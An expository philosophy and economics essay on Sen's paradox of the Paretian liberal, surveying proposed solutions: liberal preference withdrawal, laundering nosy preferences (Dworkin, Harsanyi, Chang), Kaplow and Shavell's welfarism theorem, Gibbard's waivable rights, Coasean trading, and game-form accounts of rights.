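One liberal is enough to avoid the paradox in a society of any size, as long as people's rights don't already conflict with one another. The liberal starts from a ranking that agrees with everybody's exercise of their rights, and withdraws any of their own preferences that conflict with it. Any unanimous preference that still counts must therefore agree with that ranking too. Every step by right or by unanimity moves up the same ranking, so these steps can't form a cycle. As Suzumura puts it, a liberal can veto the Pareto principle, since the principle requires everyone's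 agreement.

This also works for the three neighbours who drink wine, whose conflict arose although none of them was meddlesome. If Ana alone says that her preference for general abstinence shouldn't count, all three can go on drinking without a contradiction. Their freedom still requires at least one of them to be tolerant, but not all three. If all three insist that all their preferences count, the cycle returns.

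The remedy also has a drawback. According to Chang, Sen conceded that there is something very central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. If Prude and Lewd both want the swap, it is odd to tell them that the swap would be socially worse. Sen's answer is that one of them has asked for that preference not to be counted.

#### When the outcome depends on who is liberal

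Suzumura shows that the outcome can depend on who withdraws a preference, although it doesn't in the book example. In the proof with separate protected pairs, person 1 (v > x > y > z) decides between x and y, and person 2 (y > z > v > x) decides between z and v. If person 1 withdraws the preference for v over x that she shares with person 2, nothing beats x and society can choose it. If person 2 withdraws the shared preference for y over z instead, society can choose z. If both withdraw these preferences, society can choose either x or z.

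So a liberal may have some discretion, because thirteen rankings of these four outcomes fit both people's rights and the procedure doesn't determine which one she should start from. The procedure also requires a lot of information about other people's rights and wishes. Suzumura allows for a "passive" liberal, who only knows that she wants to respect others' rights and leaves the details, and with them the discretion, to a well-informed umpire.

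Suzumura also tried limiting rights by comparing how well off people are. Suppose everyone agrees that person 2 is worse off than person 1 in every outcome. Under Suzumura's rule, you can't insist on one outcome over another that is at least as good for whoever is worst off. Person 2 is worse off in x than in y, so person 1 can't insist on x over y. Person 2 can still insist on z over v, which rules out v. Unanimity rules out x and z, leaving y. Suzumura proves that rights limited in this way never conflict with the Pareto principle. He also points out that the other procedure might have chosen x, the worst outcome for the person who is already worse off.

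But this version measures how well off people are by their own preferences. If x and y differ only in person 1's private affairs, then person 2 is worse off in x only because he minds what she does. His nosy preference then overrides her right because he is the unluckier of the two. Anyone who agrees with Mill about offence will find this hard to accept.

#### Leaving private matters off the agenda

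The economist Michael Farrell thought it was artificial to have society rank private matters. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) reports his 1976 objection that a liberal would say there is no social choice to make between two outcomes that differ only in somebody's private affairs. Farrell proposed putting such outcomes into one group. Society would choose between groups, and private decisions would determine the outcome within the chosen group.

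If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, all four outcomes belong to a single group, because we can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's reading at a time. Society then has nothing to decide, so their shared preference for the swap is never considered. This discounts nosy preferences thoroughly without anyone having to withdraw anything. But somebody has to draw up the groups, and Farrell admitted that this would be a major political issue between those who want to leave a lot to individuals and those who want to leave them very little.

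### Filtering other people's preferences

Bigoted people rarely agree to have their preferences ignored, so several philosophers and economists have proposed that whoever adds up people's preferences should leave some out. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "laundering preferences".

#### Dworkin on personal and external preferences

Dworkin distinguished a *personal* preference, for your own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an *external* preference about what other people should get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. External preferences needn't be nosy in the sense used here. Wanting your nephew to get a place at the law school is an external preference, but it isn't nosy, because he has no right to decide alone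 whether he is admitted.

Dworkin argued that utilitarians should ignore all external preferences, because counting them is a form of double counting. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last place at a music school, and ten people who don't want to attend would like Ben to have it because they are fond of him. If everyone's preferences count, Ben has eleven supporters and Ana has one. She loses because fewer people like her, although she may want the place as much as he does. Dworkin held that this violates her right to equal concern and respect, which is what made counting everyone's preferences attractive to begin with.

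Hart replied that leaving out the ten friends is *under*counting, because each of them cares about who gets the place, and Dworkin would ignore their preferences while counting Ana's and Ben's. Chang thinks Hart has a point, since counting the friends looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that their preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

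Dworkin's fuller argument involves a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian weighs everyone's preferences equally, so Dworkin argues that she must regard the Nazi's theory as false and can't treat his preference as one more taste to satisfy. Chang finds this reasoning too broad, because it would also exclude preferences based on any other rival to utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories of justice. He also doubts that she would contradict herself by counting the Nazi's preference, since she could think his theory false and still believe that she ought to satisfy the preferences of people who hold it. But counting such preferences would put her in the awkward position of sometimes having to make people worse off in their own lives because others hold a popular theory that she is trying to refute.

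In practice, nobody can separate the personal preferences behind a vote from the external ones. Dworkin's solution was to give people rights, such as free speech and free choice in sexual relations, that take decisions away from the majority where external preferences would probably have settled them. Society then filters out those preferences in advance, when it decides which rights people have, so officials don't need to examine anyone's motives.

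#### Harsanyi on antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi defends a narrower filter in his chapter of the volume edited by Sen and Williams. He first replaces people's actual preferences with their informed ones, which he calls "true" preferences. But someone who has all the facts and reasons very carefully may still be a sadist, so Harsanyi also excludes "antisocial" preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

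Harsanyi reasons that our moral obligations to other people come from a general goodwill toward them, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community. Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of his personality, so his wishes for food and company still count as much as anyone's.

Harsanyi admitted that he had no clear test for which interests are legitimate. His examples are easy to classify, but resentment is harder. A tenant who resents her landlord may simply enjoy his misfortunes, or she may think, perhaps rightly, that he has cheated her.

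#### Goodin and Chang on the reasons for counting

Goodin justifies laundering on the grounds that our reasons for consulting people's preferences also limit which preferences we can count. Suppose a family votes on where to go on holiday because everyone's enjoyment matters equally. If the eldest child votes for the beach just to make the youngest miserable, the parents can disregard that vote for the same reason they asked everyone to vote. They don't need a theory of what makes a good holiday.

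Chang builds on Goodin and Dworkin. He would leave out external preferences, including sympathy that favours some people over others, because they are incompatible with equal concern for everyone. But he would keep preferences about your own life that come from moral or political beliefs, because he thinks what you value is up to you.

Lewd reads the book under both Chang's filter and Sen's remedy. But under Chang's filter nobody has withdrawn the shared preference for the swap, so a planner who always followed the filter would violate the Pareto principle. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take conflicts of this kind as a reason to count every preference. Chang does not go that far, but he uses the filter only when people disagree, so he would let Prude and Lewd give up their rights if both wanted to.

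### Love and moral conviction

Dworkin's filter removes many preferences that most people admire. A mother's wish that her daughter recover from an illness is external, because it is about what another person gets. In 1982 Harsanyi excluded only hostile preferences and still counted people's special concern for family and friends. Chang reports that Harsanyi later adopted Dworkin's view and excluded kind preferences too.

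The argument for leaving out preferences that come from love is stronger than it sounds. Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two equally sick children, one with a large, devoted family and the other an orphan. If the hospital counted everyone's preferences, the orphan would lose because nobody loves him. Leaving out the relatives' preferences doesn't imply that they were wrong to have them. The loved child's own wish to get well still counts, and so do her mother's preferences about her own life, such as the wish to sit by her daughter's bed.

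Leaving out moral convictions is harder to defend. A person who is neither a slave nor a slave owner may want slavery abolished, and that preference is as external as the wish to keep it. Dworkin can reply that the slaves' own preferences are enough to condemn slavery. But Sen and Williams observe that people under severe oppression may lack the courage or experience to want their freedom. If so, ignoring outsiders' convictions may exclude the only objections to slavery.

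The best response is that the abolitionist shouldn't want her moral belief counted as a preference. She thinks slavery is wrong, and it would be just as wrong if she changed her mind. Chang says a utilitarian who counts moral beliefs as preferences becomes partly a political pollster, who asks what people think is true rather than what is true. The abolitionist can still argue and vote, and if her argument is sound, it should persuade people however many people make it. But anyone who gives this response must concede that people's preferences don't settle every moral question, which some utilitarians would not grant.

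### When a personal preference rests on an external one

Some preferences are about your own life but exist only because you have views about other people's lives. Dworkin considered someone who wants less of some good on condition that other people get more. He called that preference "parasitic" on external preferences and would exclude it too.

Chang thinks this goes too far. Some people enjoy recycling because they believe it is right. If their satisfaction doesn't count, only their time and effort do, and a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. Kaplow and Shavell give a similar example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but likes pleasing an audience. If her pleasure in other people's enjoyment doesn't count, it seems she ought to stay at home. Dworkin surely didn't intend these results, but they follow if we ignore every preference that is based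 on an external one.

If we keep all such preferences, though, we also keep some very ugly ones. A racist who dislikes living next to black people can say that his preference is about his own life, because he wants to enjoy the view from his window and the people in it spoil it for him. His discomfort may be real, but by Dworkin's standard it doesn't count because it rests on contempt. The implications of Chang's standard are less clear, although he plainly doesn't want racist preferences to support segregation. He would count people's moral dislike of pornography as a reason to restrict public displays of it, provided they are concerned with what they themselves encounter and not with how others live. The racist can claim that he, too, is concerned with what he encounters.

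One way to separate the cases is to ask what it would take to satisfy each person. The recycler needs only her own rubbish and time. The racist could also use only what is his by moving house, however bad his reasons. But if he wants the council to keep black families out of the street, other people have to give up their homes for his comfort. Chang cites *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court drew a line of this kind. The court held that a state couldn't deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. It said that private biases may be beyond the law's reach but that the law can't give effect to them.

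The pornography case is harder to classify, because restricting public displays also limits what other people may do. Perhaps the restriction is acceptable because it limits them only slightly and leaves them free to look in private, whereas the families excluded from the street lose a great deal. But then we are weighing the effects on each side, not just checking what kind of preference it is.

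### Whether every preference is nosy

Graham argues that any good case for excluding nosy preferences has to mention the consequences of acting on them, as well as people's rights and intentions. But acting on any preference has consequences for others. It also has causal preconditions, things that must have happened for the action to be possible, and Graham holds that these matter morally too. So some of the features that make nosy preferences objectionable are present in every other preference.

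Even Ana's wish for pink walls could harm other people. Somebody has to make the paint, and perhaps the factory pollutes a river. People downstream are then worse off because of what she wants, though she has never thought about them. Ben's disapproval of her walls may have harmed nobody so far. If we exclude preferences because of their effects on other people, it isn't obvious that we should start with his.

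The best reply is that the harm to others is a side effect of Ana getting what she wants, whereas Ben's preference is about Ana's walls. If the factory could make the same paint without polluting the river, Ana would be just as happy, and probably happier. But Ben can't get what he wants unless Ana's walls are white. Chang cites a similar distinction in defence of ordinary tastes. A liking for music benefits people with musical talent over everyone else, but only incidentally, while a preference that favours one group of people over another is partial by its nature.

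This reply distinguishes nosy preferences from other preferences that affect people, but it doesn't show that nosy ones are worse. A polluted river may well matter more than Ben's frown. To answer Graham fully, a defender of filtering has to give up the claim that nosy preferences are objectionable because they are especially harmful. She can say instead that we should weigh everyone's legitimate claims when we assess harm, including those of the people downstream, and that Ben's preference gives him no claim over Ana's walls. But then she relies on the idea that the walls are Ana's to decide about, as Mill relied on the owner's claim to the purse.

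### Object, motive or effect

The proposals differ on why a preference should be discounted. Suppose three people want Ana to paint her walls white. Ben wants it out of spite. Chloe wants it because she has read that pink rooms make people anxious, and she worries about Ana. The owner of the paint shop wants it because he has surplus white paint to sell.

If we judge preferences by what they are about (their *object*), we exclude Ben's and Chloe's and keep the shopkeeper's, which is about his own income. Sen and Dworkin both take roughly this approach, though Sen leaves it to people to withdraw their own nosy preferences. If we judge by *motive*, as Harsanyi did in 1982, we exclude only Ben's. If we judge by the *effects* of acting on a preference, we treat all three alike, because Ana would lose her pink walls in each case.

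An object test treats Chloe's kindness like Ben's spite, which seems unfair to her. A motive test distinguishes them, but it requires us to know why people want things, and Ben can easily say that he too is worried about Ana. Judging by effects avoids guessing at motives, but it makes Ana's own wish for pink paint as open to question as Ben's objection to it.

Motive makes no difference to the conflict that Sen discovered. In Suzumura's version, Prude fears how Lewd might behave after reading the book, and Lewd wants to educate a reactionary. These motives are more respectable than resenting somebody's pleasure or enjoying their discomfort, but the orderings are the same and produce the same cycle, so a filter that removed only malice would leave it in place. Motive does matter a good deal in deciding how much Ana should care about what her neighbours think. She has a reason to listen to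 Chloe that she doesn't have to listen to Ben, even if neither should get a vote on her walls.

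## The view that every preference counts and rights may be traded

A planner who ignores nosy preferences gives the book to Lewd, although Prude and Lewd would both rather that Prude read it. Nobody else is involved, so the planner isn't protecting a third party. The simplest argument for counting every preference is that refusing an outcome everyone prefers makes everyone worse off in their own judgment.

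*Welfarists* hold that we should judge which of two outcomes is socially better only by people's utilities. They count Ben's utility the same whether it comes from his own white walls or from Ana's. Kaplow and Shavell, who defend this view, call every other consideration "fairness". That includes the ideas that rewards should follow merit and that punishments should fit crimes, as well as any proposal to discount nosy preferences.

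Welfarists can still support legal rights. Chang says that Kaplow and Shavell see these rights as rules for officials who can't be trusted to use their discretion to increase welfare. Chang objects that liberals also need rights against officials who do use it to increase welfare, since that welfare may include a majority's pleasure in other people's exclusion.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, generalized the conflict Sen had found between rights and the Pareto principle. They considered methods that assign a numerical score to every complete description of the world. If the score meets a continuity condition and depends on something besides people's utilities, then in at least one case the method must rank one outcome above another that everyone strictly prefers.

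Suppose two systems of criminal justice, A and B, give each person exactly the same utility, but punishments always fit the crime under A and never do under B. Someone who believes punishments should fit the crime scores A at 100 and B at 90. A third system, B+, is the same as B except that everyone gets a little more of some good they all like, such as money. Everyone is indifferent between A and B, so everyone strictly prefers B+ to A. But because the scoring method is continuous, a small enough gift leaves the score of B+ below 100, and the method ranks A above B+ even though everyone prefers B+.

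Without continuity, the score could jump, as it does in a ranking Chang proposes. The ranking follows a fairness criterion except where a unanimous preference requires otherwise, so it puts A above B but puts B+, which gives each person a penny more than B, above A. Kaplow and Shavell think it odd for such trivial changes to alter the whole basis of a decision. Fairness doesn't affect how Chang ranks a reform that benefits everyone, even if one person gains only a penny, but it does if that person loses a penny instead.

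Chang answers that the two pennies make a difference. When one person loses, the reform sacrifices her to satisfy others, and we can ask whether their reasons are good enough, but nobody is sacrificed when everyone gains. This is a good defence of fairness principles that protect people from one another. It is a weaker defence of the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not anyone benefits, because on that view fairness doesn't depend on there being a victim to complain.

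Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, points out that Kaplow and Shavell equate non-welfarism with violating *Pareto indifference*, the principle that if everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, society must be too. This is more controversial than the weak Pareto principle. Many people would accept a unanimous preference as final but would let justice break a tie, as it does between A and B. Only continuity makes it impossible to hold both views.

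#### What the theorem proves about welfarism

Critics also questioned whether the theorem establishes welfarism at all. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) uses the standard definition in social choice theory, which allows a ranking of outcomes to use only information about utilities. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang argued in 2003 that welfarism in this sense has two requirements. The first is that only utilities may matter within a society whose members have given preferences. The second is that societies with different preferences must all use the same method of turning utilities into a social ranking. A rule that weighed utilities one way in a spiteful society and another way in a kind one would meet the first requirement but not the second.

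In a reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree that their theorem doesn't establish the second demand without further assumptions. They consider this irrelevant because the fairness principles they oppose already violate the first demand. Someone who wants punishments to fit crimes wants this in her own society, and a welfarist society that merely differed from its neighbours wouldn't satisfy her.

#### People who already reject the Pareto principle

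The theorem shows that if you accept the Pareto principle and continuity, you can't give weight to anything but utility. Sen had already concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. He can accept the theorem and draw the opposite conclusion, that some things besides utility matter and so the principle is not always right. The proof gives no independent reason to prefer one conclusion to the other.

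The proof also doesn't show how much worse off a fairness principle makes people. In the example, the mistake the method is guaranteed to make may be as small as denying everyone a penny. That is enough for a contradiction, but someone who cares about just punishment might think it well worth a penny each. Kaplow and Shavell go further than the proof when they infer that fairness should have no weight even where people disagree and the Pareto principle doesn't apply.

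Chang points out another complication in Kaplow and Shavell's view. Because they include people's "tastes for fairness" in utility, one person who always prefers the fair outcome is enough to prevent the conflict between fairness and the Pareto principle, just as one liberal is enough to avoid Sen's paradox. The conflict arises only because their theorem has to cover societies in which nobody has that preference.

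### Angelina, Edwin and the judge

One can accept the Pareto principle and still want people to have rights. Gibbard's 1974 paper keeps both by letting people waive their rights. His example involves Angelina, who wants to marry Edwin but would settle for a judge. The judge wants whatever she wants. Edwin would like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. From best to worst, their rankings are:

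- Angelina: she marries Edwin, she marries the judge, she and Edwin both stay single.
- Edwin: he and Angelina both stay single, he marries her, she marries the judge.

Angelina has a right to marry the willing judge instead of staying single, and Edwin has a right to stay single instead of marrying Angelina. This gives the same cycle as the book:

1. By Angelina's right, marrying the judge is better than both staying single.
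2. By Edwin's right, both staying single is better than his marrying Angelina.
3. By the Pareto principle, Edwin marrying Angelina is better than the judge marrying her. Angelina and Edwin both prefer it, and the judge agrees with Angelina.

Edwin can insist on staying single, but this helps him only if Angelina stays single too, and he has no right to require that. If he uses his right, she uses hers and marries the judge, the outcome he likes least. If he waives it, he marries her and gets his second choice.

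Gibbard turned this reasoning into a rule. Roughly, you waive a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to something you like no better than what you would have had otherwise. Edwin therefore waives his right. Angelina keeps hers, because if she chooses the judge over staying single, the only unanimous preference that then applies is for her to marry Edwin instead, and she likes him even more. So Angelina marries Edwin, and the cycle no longer arises. Gibbard proved that rights limited in this way never conflict with the Pareto principle, whatever people's preferences are. He concluded that a libertarian can keep the principle and still claim that "in a strong sense, everyone has rights".

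The rule needs accurate information about what other people would do. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she tells the truth, Edwin has no reason to propose, and both stay single. If she pretends she would accept the judge, Edwin proposes and she gets her first choice. Chang cites a 1978 paper by the economist Edi Karni showing that people can manipulate Gibbard's solution in this way.

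Waiving a right is also different from having a rule decide that you have waived it. Gibbard's test uses only people's preferences, so it can apply before anyone has spoken to Edwin. If he thinks it over, understands that he will lose Angelina to the judge, and still refuses to marry, a liberal official surely shouldn't take him to the church just because his ranking implies he ought to go. The contract solution avoids this problem by requiring people to actually agree.

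### Trading rights

Edwin needs no special promise from Angelina, because once she has married him she can't marry the judge. But Holbo (2009) notes in *Lewd and Prude* that a book can be read more than once, so Prude must be reading it on condition that Lewd doesn't. They need a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to.

Bernholz (1974), in *Is a paretian liberal really impossible?*, concluded that Sen had only found situations in which society should use some decision rule other than liberalism. In the contract solution, that rule is exchange, where each person starts with a right and may give it up for something they want more. Harel and Nitzan (1987), in *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox*, also offer such a solution.

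In the proof with separate protected pairs, an exchange of rights can remove the cycle. Person 1 ranks v > x > y > z and decides between x and y. Person 2 ranks y > z > v > x and decides between z and v. If they swap, person 1 decides between z and v and puts v above z, while person 2 decides between x and y and puts y above x. Both still prefer v to x and y to z. These four rankings contain no cycle, and nothing beats either v or y.

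Both people have a reason to swap rights, because each is meddlesome in Blau's sense, with a stronger preference over the other's pair than over their own. The same meddlesomeness causes Sen's conflict. But the swap doesn't decide everything, since person 1 likes v best, person 2 likes y best, and they still have to choose.

#### Coase and the price of a book

The economist Ronald Coase made a closely related argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops and the two can bargain. If a fence costs less than the damage, they will put one up whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for trampled crops. More generally, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which right, people will trade until no further trade could benefit them all. The result is efficient whoever starts with the right, though the law still affects who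 pays whom.

Schwartz applies this to the book. If Lewd owns the only copy, she can sell it to Prude for a high price, and he can lock it away. Suppose that reading it is worth £20 to her and that stopping her is worth £50 to him. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off than if she read it. If Prude owns the book from the start, Lewd will offer at most £20 and he will refuse. Nobody reads it in either case, but Lewd gets the money only if she owned the book first.

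Unlike the contract to swap readers, Schwartz's sale ends with nobody reading. That is Lewd's last choice in Sen's example, and she accepts it because she is paid. Sen's three outcomes don't include payments, so Schwartz has added new ones. This is fair if the question is how real people might settle such a dispute, but it doesn't show a mistake in the proof.

Money also allows trades where a swap is impossible. Ana doesn't care about Ben's walls, so he can't persuade her to paint hers white by offering to paint his pink, but he can offer her £300. She will accept only if she prefers white walls with the money to pink walls without it, and otherwise her walls stay pink.

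Counting every preference and letting people trade rights can lead to different results here. A welfarist adds Ben's wish to the total even if Ana never agrees, and enough neighbours like him could outweigh her. When people trade rights, his wish has an effect only if she consents. Chang reports that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner endorsed a system of rights in which a sadist would have to buy his victims' consent at whatever price they demanded.

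Montesano (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal, Game Theory and Negotiation*, argues that Sen's conflict arises because people's choices have *externalities*, or effects on others, and because the theorem treats people as isolated individuals who can't negotiate. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, also attribute the conflict to externalities, but they suggest making a person decisive only if her choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. Lewd could then lose her right because Prude minds so much, whereas under Coase's approach she keeps it unless Prude buys it from her.

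Brennan (2015), in *Liberty, Preference Satisfaction, and the Case against Categories*, also compares Sen with Coase and treats the conflict between liberty and preference satisfaction as a matter of degree. A society can achieve each to some extent without achieving either perfectly. This makes the problem look more like an ordinary trade-off than an impossibility, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

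### Sen's replies

Sen agreed that people should generally be free to exchange their rights. But he objected that Gibbard's rule always overrides a right when it conflicts with unanimity, so people's preferences about their own lives give way to their preferences about other people's lives. Chang answers that this happens only within one person's ranking. Prude gives up his wish not to read the book because he cares more about what Lewd reads, and nobody else has decided for him which wish matters more.

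#### A liberal may refuse the contract

Sen then questioned whether Prude and Lewd would want the contract. He wrote that it need not come about if people "attach some importance to minding their own business". Lewd may enjoy the idea of Prude reading the book and still think that she should read what she likes and let him do the same. She would then be refusing a trade that is allowed and would suit her desires.

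Chang thinks Lewd's refusal removes the conflict. Lewd now prefers, all things considered, not to trade, so the swap no longer has unanimous support. Sen responded by distinguishing what people desire, or what would make them happy, from what they choose. Prude and Lewd might both be happier with the swap even though Lewd refuses it on principle, and a Pareto principle about happiness would then still favour it.

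But such a principle is hard to defend, and Chang shows why with an example of a society with one member. A woman would enjoy a book but doesn't read it because of a moral commitment. Reading it would be better if only her enjoyment counted. It would be strange to call this a paradox about liberty, since she is free to read the book and has decided not to.

Sen could answer that he is asking what a liberal ought to do when someone offers her such a contract. Chang replies that Lewd can't refuse for the sake of Prude's right not to read, because Prude is the one who wants to waive it. Lewd would have to refuse for the sake of her own freedom to read, which she values less than getting Prude to read. The political philosopher Brian Barry denied that liberalism requires her to refuse. In his view, it protects a person's sphere from unwanted interference and leaves her free to trade what is in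 it.

Barry seems right about what liberals should allow, but Lewd may still have a reason to refuse the trade. She may think that wanting to control what another person reads is a bad habit, and that she shouldn't give anything up to indulge it. That is a view about how to live, and a liberal state can let her act on it without sharing it.

#### Policing a promise to read

Enforcement is a harder problem. Once Prude has the book, he does best to leave it unread if Lewd keeps her promise, and she does best to find another copy if he keeps his. Sen pointed out that Lewd can't be sure Prude will really read it. Someone would have to watch that he isn't just turning the pages and that she never opens a copy. Sen regarded such policing as a threat to liberty in itself.

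Chang classes such difficulties as practical ones, which may prevent the trade but don't show that it would be bad, and Sen conceded this. This is a good answer if the only difficulty is the expense of checking, but it is less convincing when checking means sending an inspector into Prude's study. Prude and Lewd agreed that "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads", but they may not agree that "Prude reads under supervision, and officials search Lewd's shelves" is better, and that may be the only version of the swap that a state can guarantee.

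A commenter on Holbo's post made a similar point about the state's role. Courts enforce contracts with penalties and ultimately with force, and a liberal state shouldn't enforce some agreements, such as paying drug addicts to be sterilized. Another commenter thought Prude and Lewd only needed an understanding between friends. No one has to inspect anything if they trust each other, but if they don't, Lewd will probably read the book, and both will wish they had been able to make a binding promise.

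### Whether consent answers Sen

The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected Sen's conclusion in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). In his telling, Lewd wants Prude to read the book because it might corrupt him into liking pornography, and Prude would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it because he thinks that is less dangerous. They agree that Prude alone will read it. Sen considers this an illiberal result of the Pareto principle, but Cohen objects that an outcome both parties freely choose isn't illiberal. Holbo agrees, and suggests that Sen has confused a liberal society, which lets people make eccentric agreements, with a society of model liberals.

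Cohen's objection works when the parties have agreed to the swap. It doesn't cover a planner who notices that both would prefer the swap and assigns Prude the book without asking. In both cases Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, but Prude decides what to read only in the first. Sen's theorem is about how society should rank outcomes, and his outcomes don't record how they came about. So the agreement can be liberal, as Cohen says, even though no ranking of the outcomes meets Sen's conditions.

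The economist D. K. Osborne tried to show that the conditions themselves could never conflict. He argued that the Pareto principle applies only when people agree and the liberal principle only when they disagree, so the two never apply at the same time. Sen called this a plain logical error, because the principles' rankings of different pairs of outcomes can form a cycle even though they never conflict over a single pair. Chang defends a version of Osborne's idea that changes the liberal principle, so that it no longer ranks a pair when the person with the right wants to waive it. This removes the cycle but gives up Sen's condition, under which a decisive person's preference settles the ranking of the pair whatever other options are available.

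Whether trading rights answers Sen depends on what a right is for. If Prude's right exists to let him control what he reads, he uses that control when he trades it, and Sen's condition is too strong. If the right is meant to ensure that his own tastes decide what he reads, the trade defeats its purpose, because he ends up reading a book he dislikes to keep Lewd from reading it. The first view is closer to how people treat most rights. For example, a liberal has no reason to worry that someone who sells her house has lost her property rights.

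#### When bargaining is costly

Even on that view, people have to be able to reach an agreement. In a village of 101 people, each might lose 1 by giving up their evening wine and gain 0.02 for each other person who gives it up. If they all abstain, each gains 2 and loses 1, so everyone would sign an agreement to abstain if the alternative were that everyone drinks. But a villager who stays out while the other 100 abstain gains the same 2 and keeps drinking. If too many people try this, the agreement fails, because it benefits its members only when at least 52 people join.

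The village could make the agreement void unless everyone signs. Then no villager gains by staying out, but each can demand a payment for her signature, and the talks may never end. If they can't agree, everyone goes on drinking although everyone would prefer that nobody did. A welfarist might then support a ban, since it gives them all what they want. A liberal would worry that the ban also applies to the next person who moves in, who just likes wine and never had a right to drink that she could trade away.

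#### When the parties are unequal

A voluntary trade makes both parties better off than they would have been without it, but that doesn't mean they started from a fair position. Suppose a landlord who dislikes a certain religion offers a lower rent to tenants who stop attending its services. If he is the only landlord who does this, believers can rent elsewhere. If every landlord in town makes giving up worship a condition of the lease, a believer must choose between her religion and a home. If she signs, she is better off than she would be sleeping in the street, but that is a poor reason to say her religious liberty is intact.

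Basu (2007), in *Coercion, Contract and the Limits of the Market*, observes that economists rely on a "principle of free contract" without saying much about what makes a contract voluntary. He looks for rules a welfarist could accept about when to override this principle, without appealing to rights or duties. This is difficult in the landlords' case because banning the leases would help believers and disappoint landlords, so there is no unanimous preference to follow. A welfarist has to weigh the believers' worship against the landlords' dislike of it, and therefore decide whether a nosy preference should count when satisfying it would make someone else worse off.

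Trading can also reward people for provoking nosy preferences. If Ben will pay £300 to avoid pink walls, Ana has a reason to say she is considering pink even if she prefers white, as long as he will believe her. Once he has paid, she can try to get a second payment by saying she likes orange.

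## The view that a right protects a choice, whatever anyone prefers

A contract between Prude and Lewd makes sense only if each already has a right to decide what to read. Sen described such a right as a constraint on society's ranking. If Prude prefers not to read the book, society must rank his not reading it above his reading it. Several philosophers and economists think this is the wrong way to describe a right. In their view, Ana's right to choose the colour of her walls means that society has no decision to make about them, not that it must rank pink above white when she prefers pink.

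Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, made this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as constraints on social choice. People exercise their rights as they please, which fixes some features of the world. If more than one outcome remains possible, society chooses among them and can consult people's preferences. Nozick held that if you have a right to live in either Massachusetts or New York and you choose Massachusetts, outcomes in which you live in New York have no place in the social ranking.

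Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, and Prude leaves his shut while Lewd reads hers. Their choices exclude the other three outcomes, including the swap that both would prefer, in which he reads and she doesn't. Only one outcome remains, so the Pareto principle has nothing to compare it with. Farrell kept the swap off society's agenda in much the same way, by grouping such outcomes as private before anyone acted.

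Nozick avoids the contradiction by giving up part of the Pareto principle, since he counts a unanimous preference only if it concerns something that people's rights have left open. Sen also thought that unanimous preferences should sometimes be overridden. But he thought that a right determines which of two outcomes is socially better, and Nozick denied this.

### Rights as permitted actions

The economist Robert Sugden also argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading description of liberty. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, summarize the alternative, which they call the procedural approach. A society makes decisions by following rules, which allow each person certain actions and determine what results from each combination of actions. Your rights depend on what those rules let you and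 other people do, so we can find out whether you have a right without knowing what anybody prefers.

The usual way to write down such rules is a *game form*. In game theory, a game consists of the players, the actions open to them, the results of those actions, and how much each player likes each result. If we delete the last part, we have a game form. Here is the game form for the two readers:

| | Lewd reads her copy | Lewd leaves hers shut |
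|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads his copy** | Both read | Only Prude reads |
| **Prude leaves his shut** | Only Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude's right lets him choose a row, and Lewd's lets her choose a column. Neither can choose an outcome alone, because each outcome depends on both choices. The table leaves out actions the rules forbid, such as burning the other person's copy. Prude may be able to burn Lewd's book, just as a warlord may be able to kill without anyone stopping him, but neither has a right to do it. Advocates of this approach usually assume that nobody's rights are violated as long as everyone sticks to permitted actions. If so, all four outcomes in the table are compatible with both people's rights.

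### Choosing a shirt without getting the preferred outcome

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) used a simple example to argue that Sen's condition conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. Two people, whom we can call Ana and Ben, each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each may wear either. Ana would like their shirts to match, while Ben would like them to differ. With Ana's shirt first, they rank the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

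- Ana: (white, white), (blue, blue), (white, blue), (blue, white)
- Ben: (white, blue), (blue, white), (white, white), (blue, blue)

They get dressed at the same time, and neither knows what the other prefers. Suppose both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible outcome is better. If Ana wears white, the worst she can get is her third choice, (white, blue). If she wears blue, she might get her last choice, (blue, white), so she wears white. Ben's worst outcome is his third choice, (white, white), if he wears white and his last choice, (blue, blue), if he wears blue, so he wears white too.

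The outcome is (white, white). Ben would have preferred (white, blue), which differs only in the colour of his own shirt. If he is decisive over these two outcomes, Sen's condition rules out (white, white) whenever (white, blue) is available. But Ben was free to put on either shirt, so it would be strange to say that anyone had violated his right to choose.

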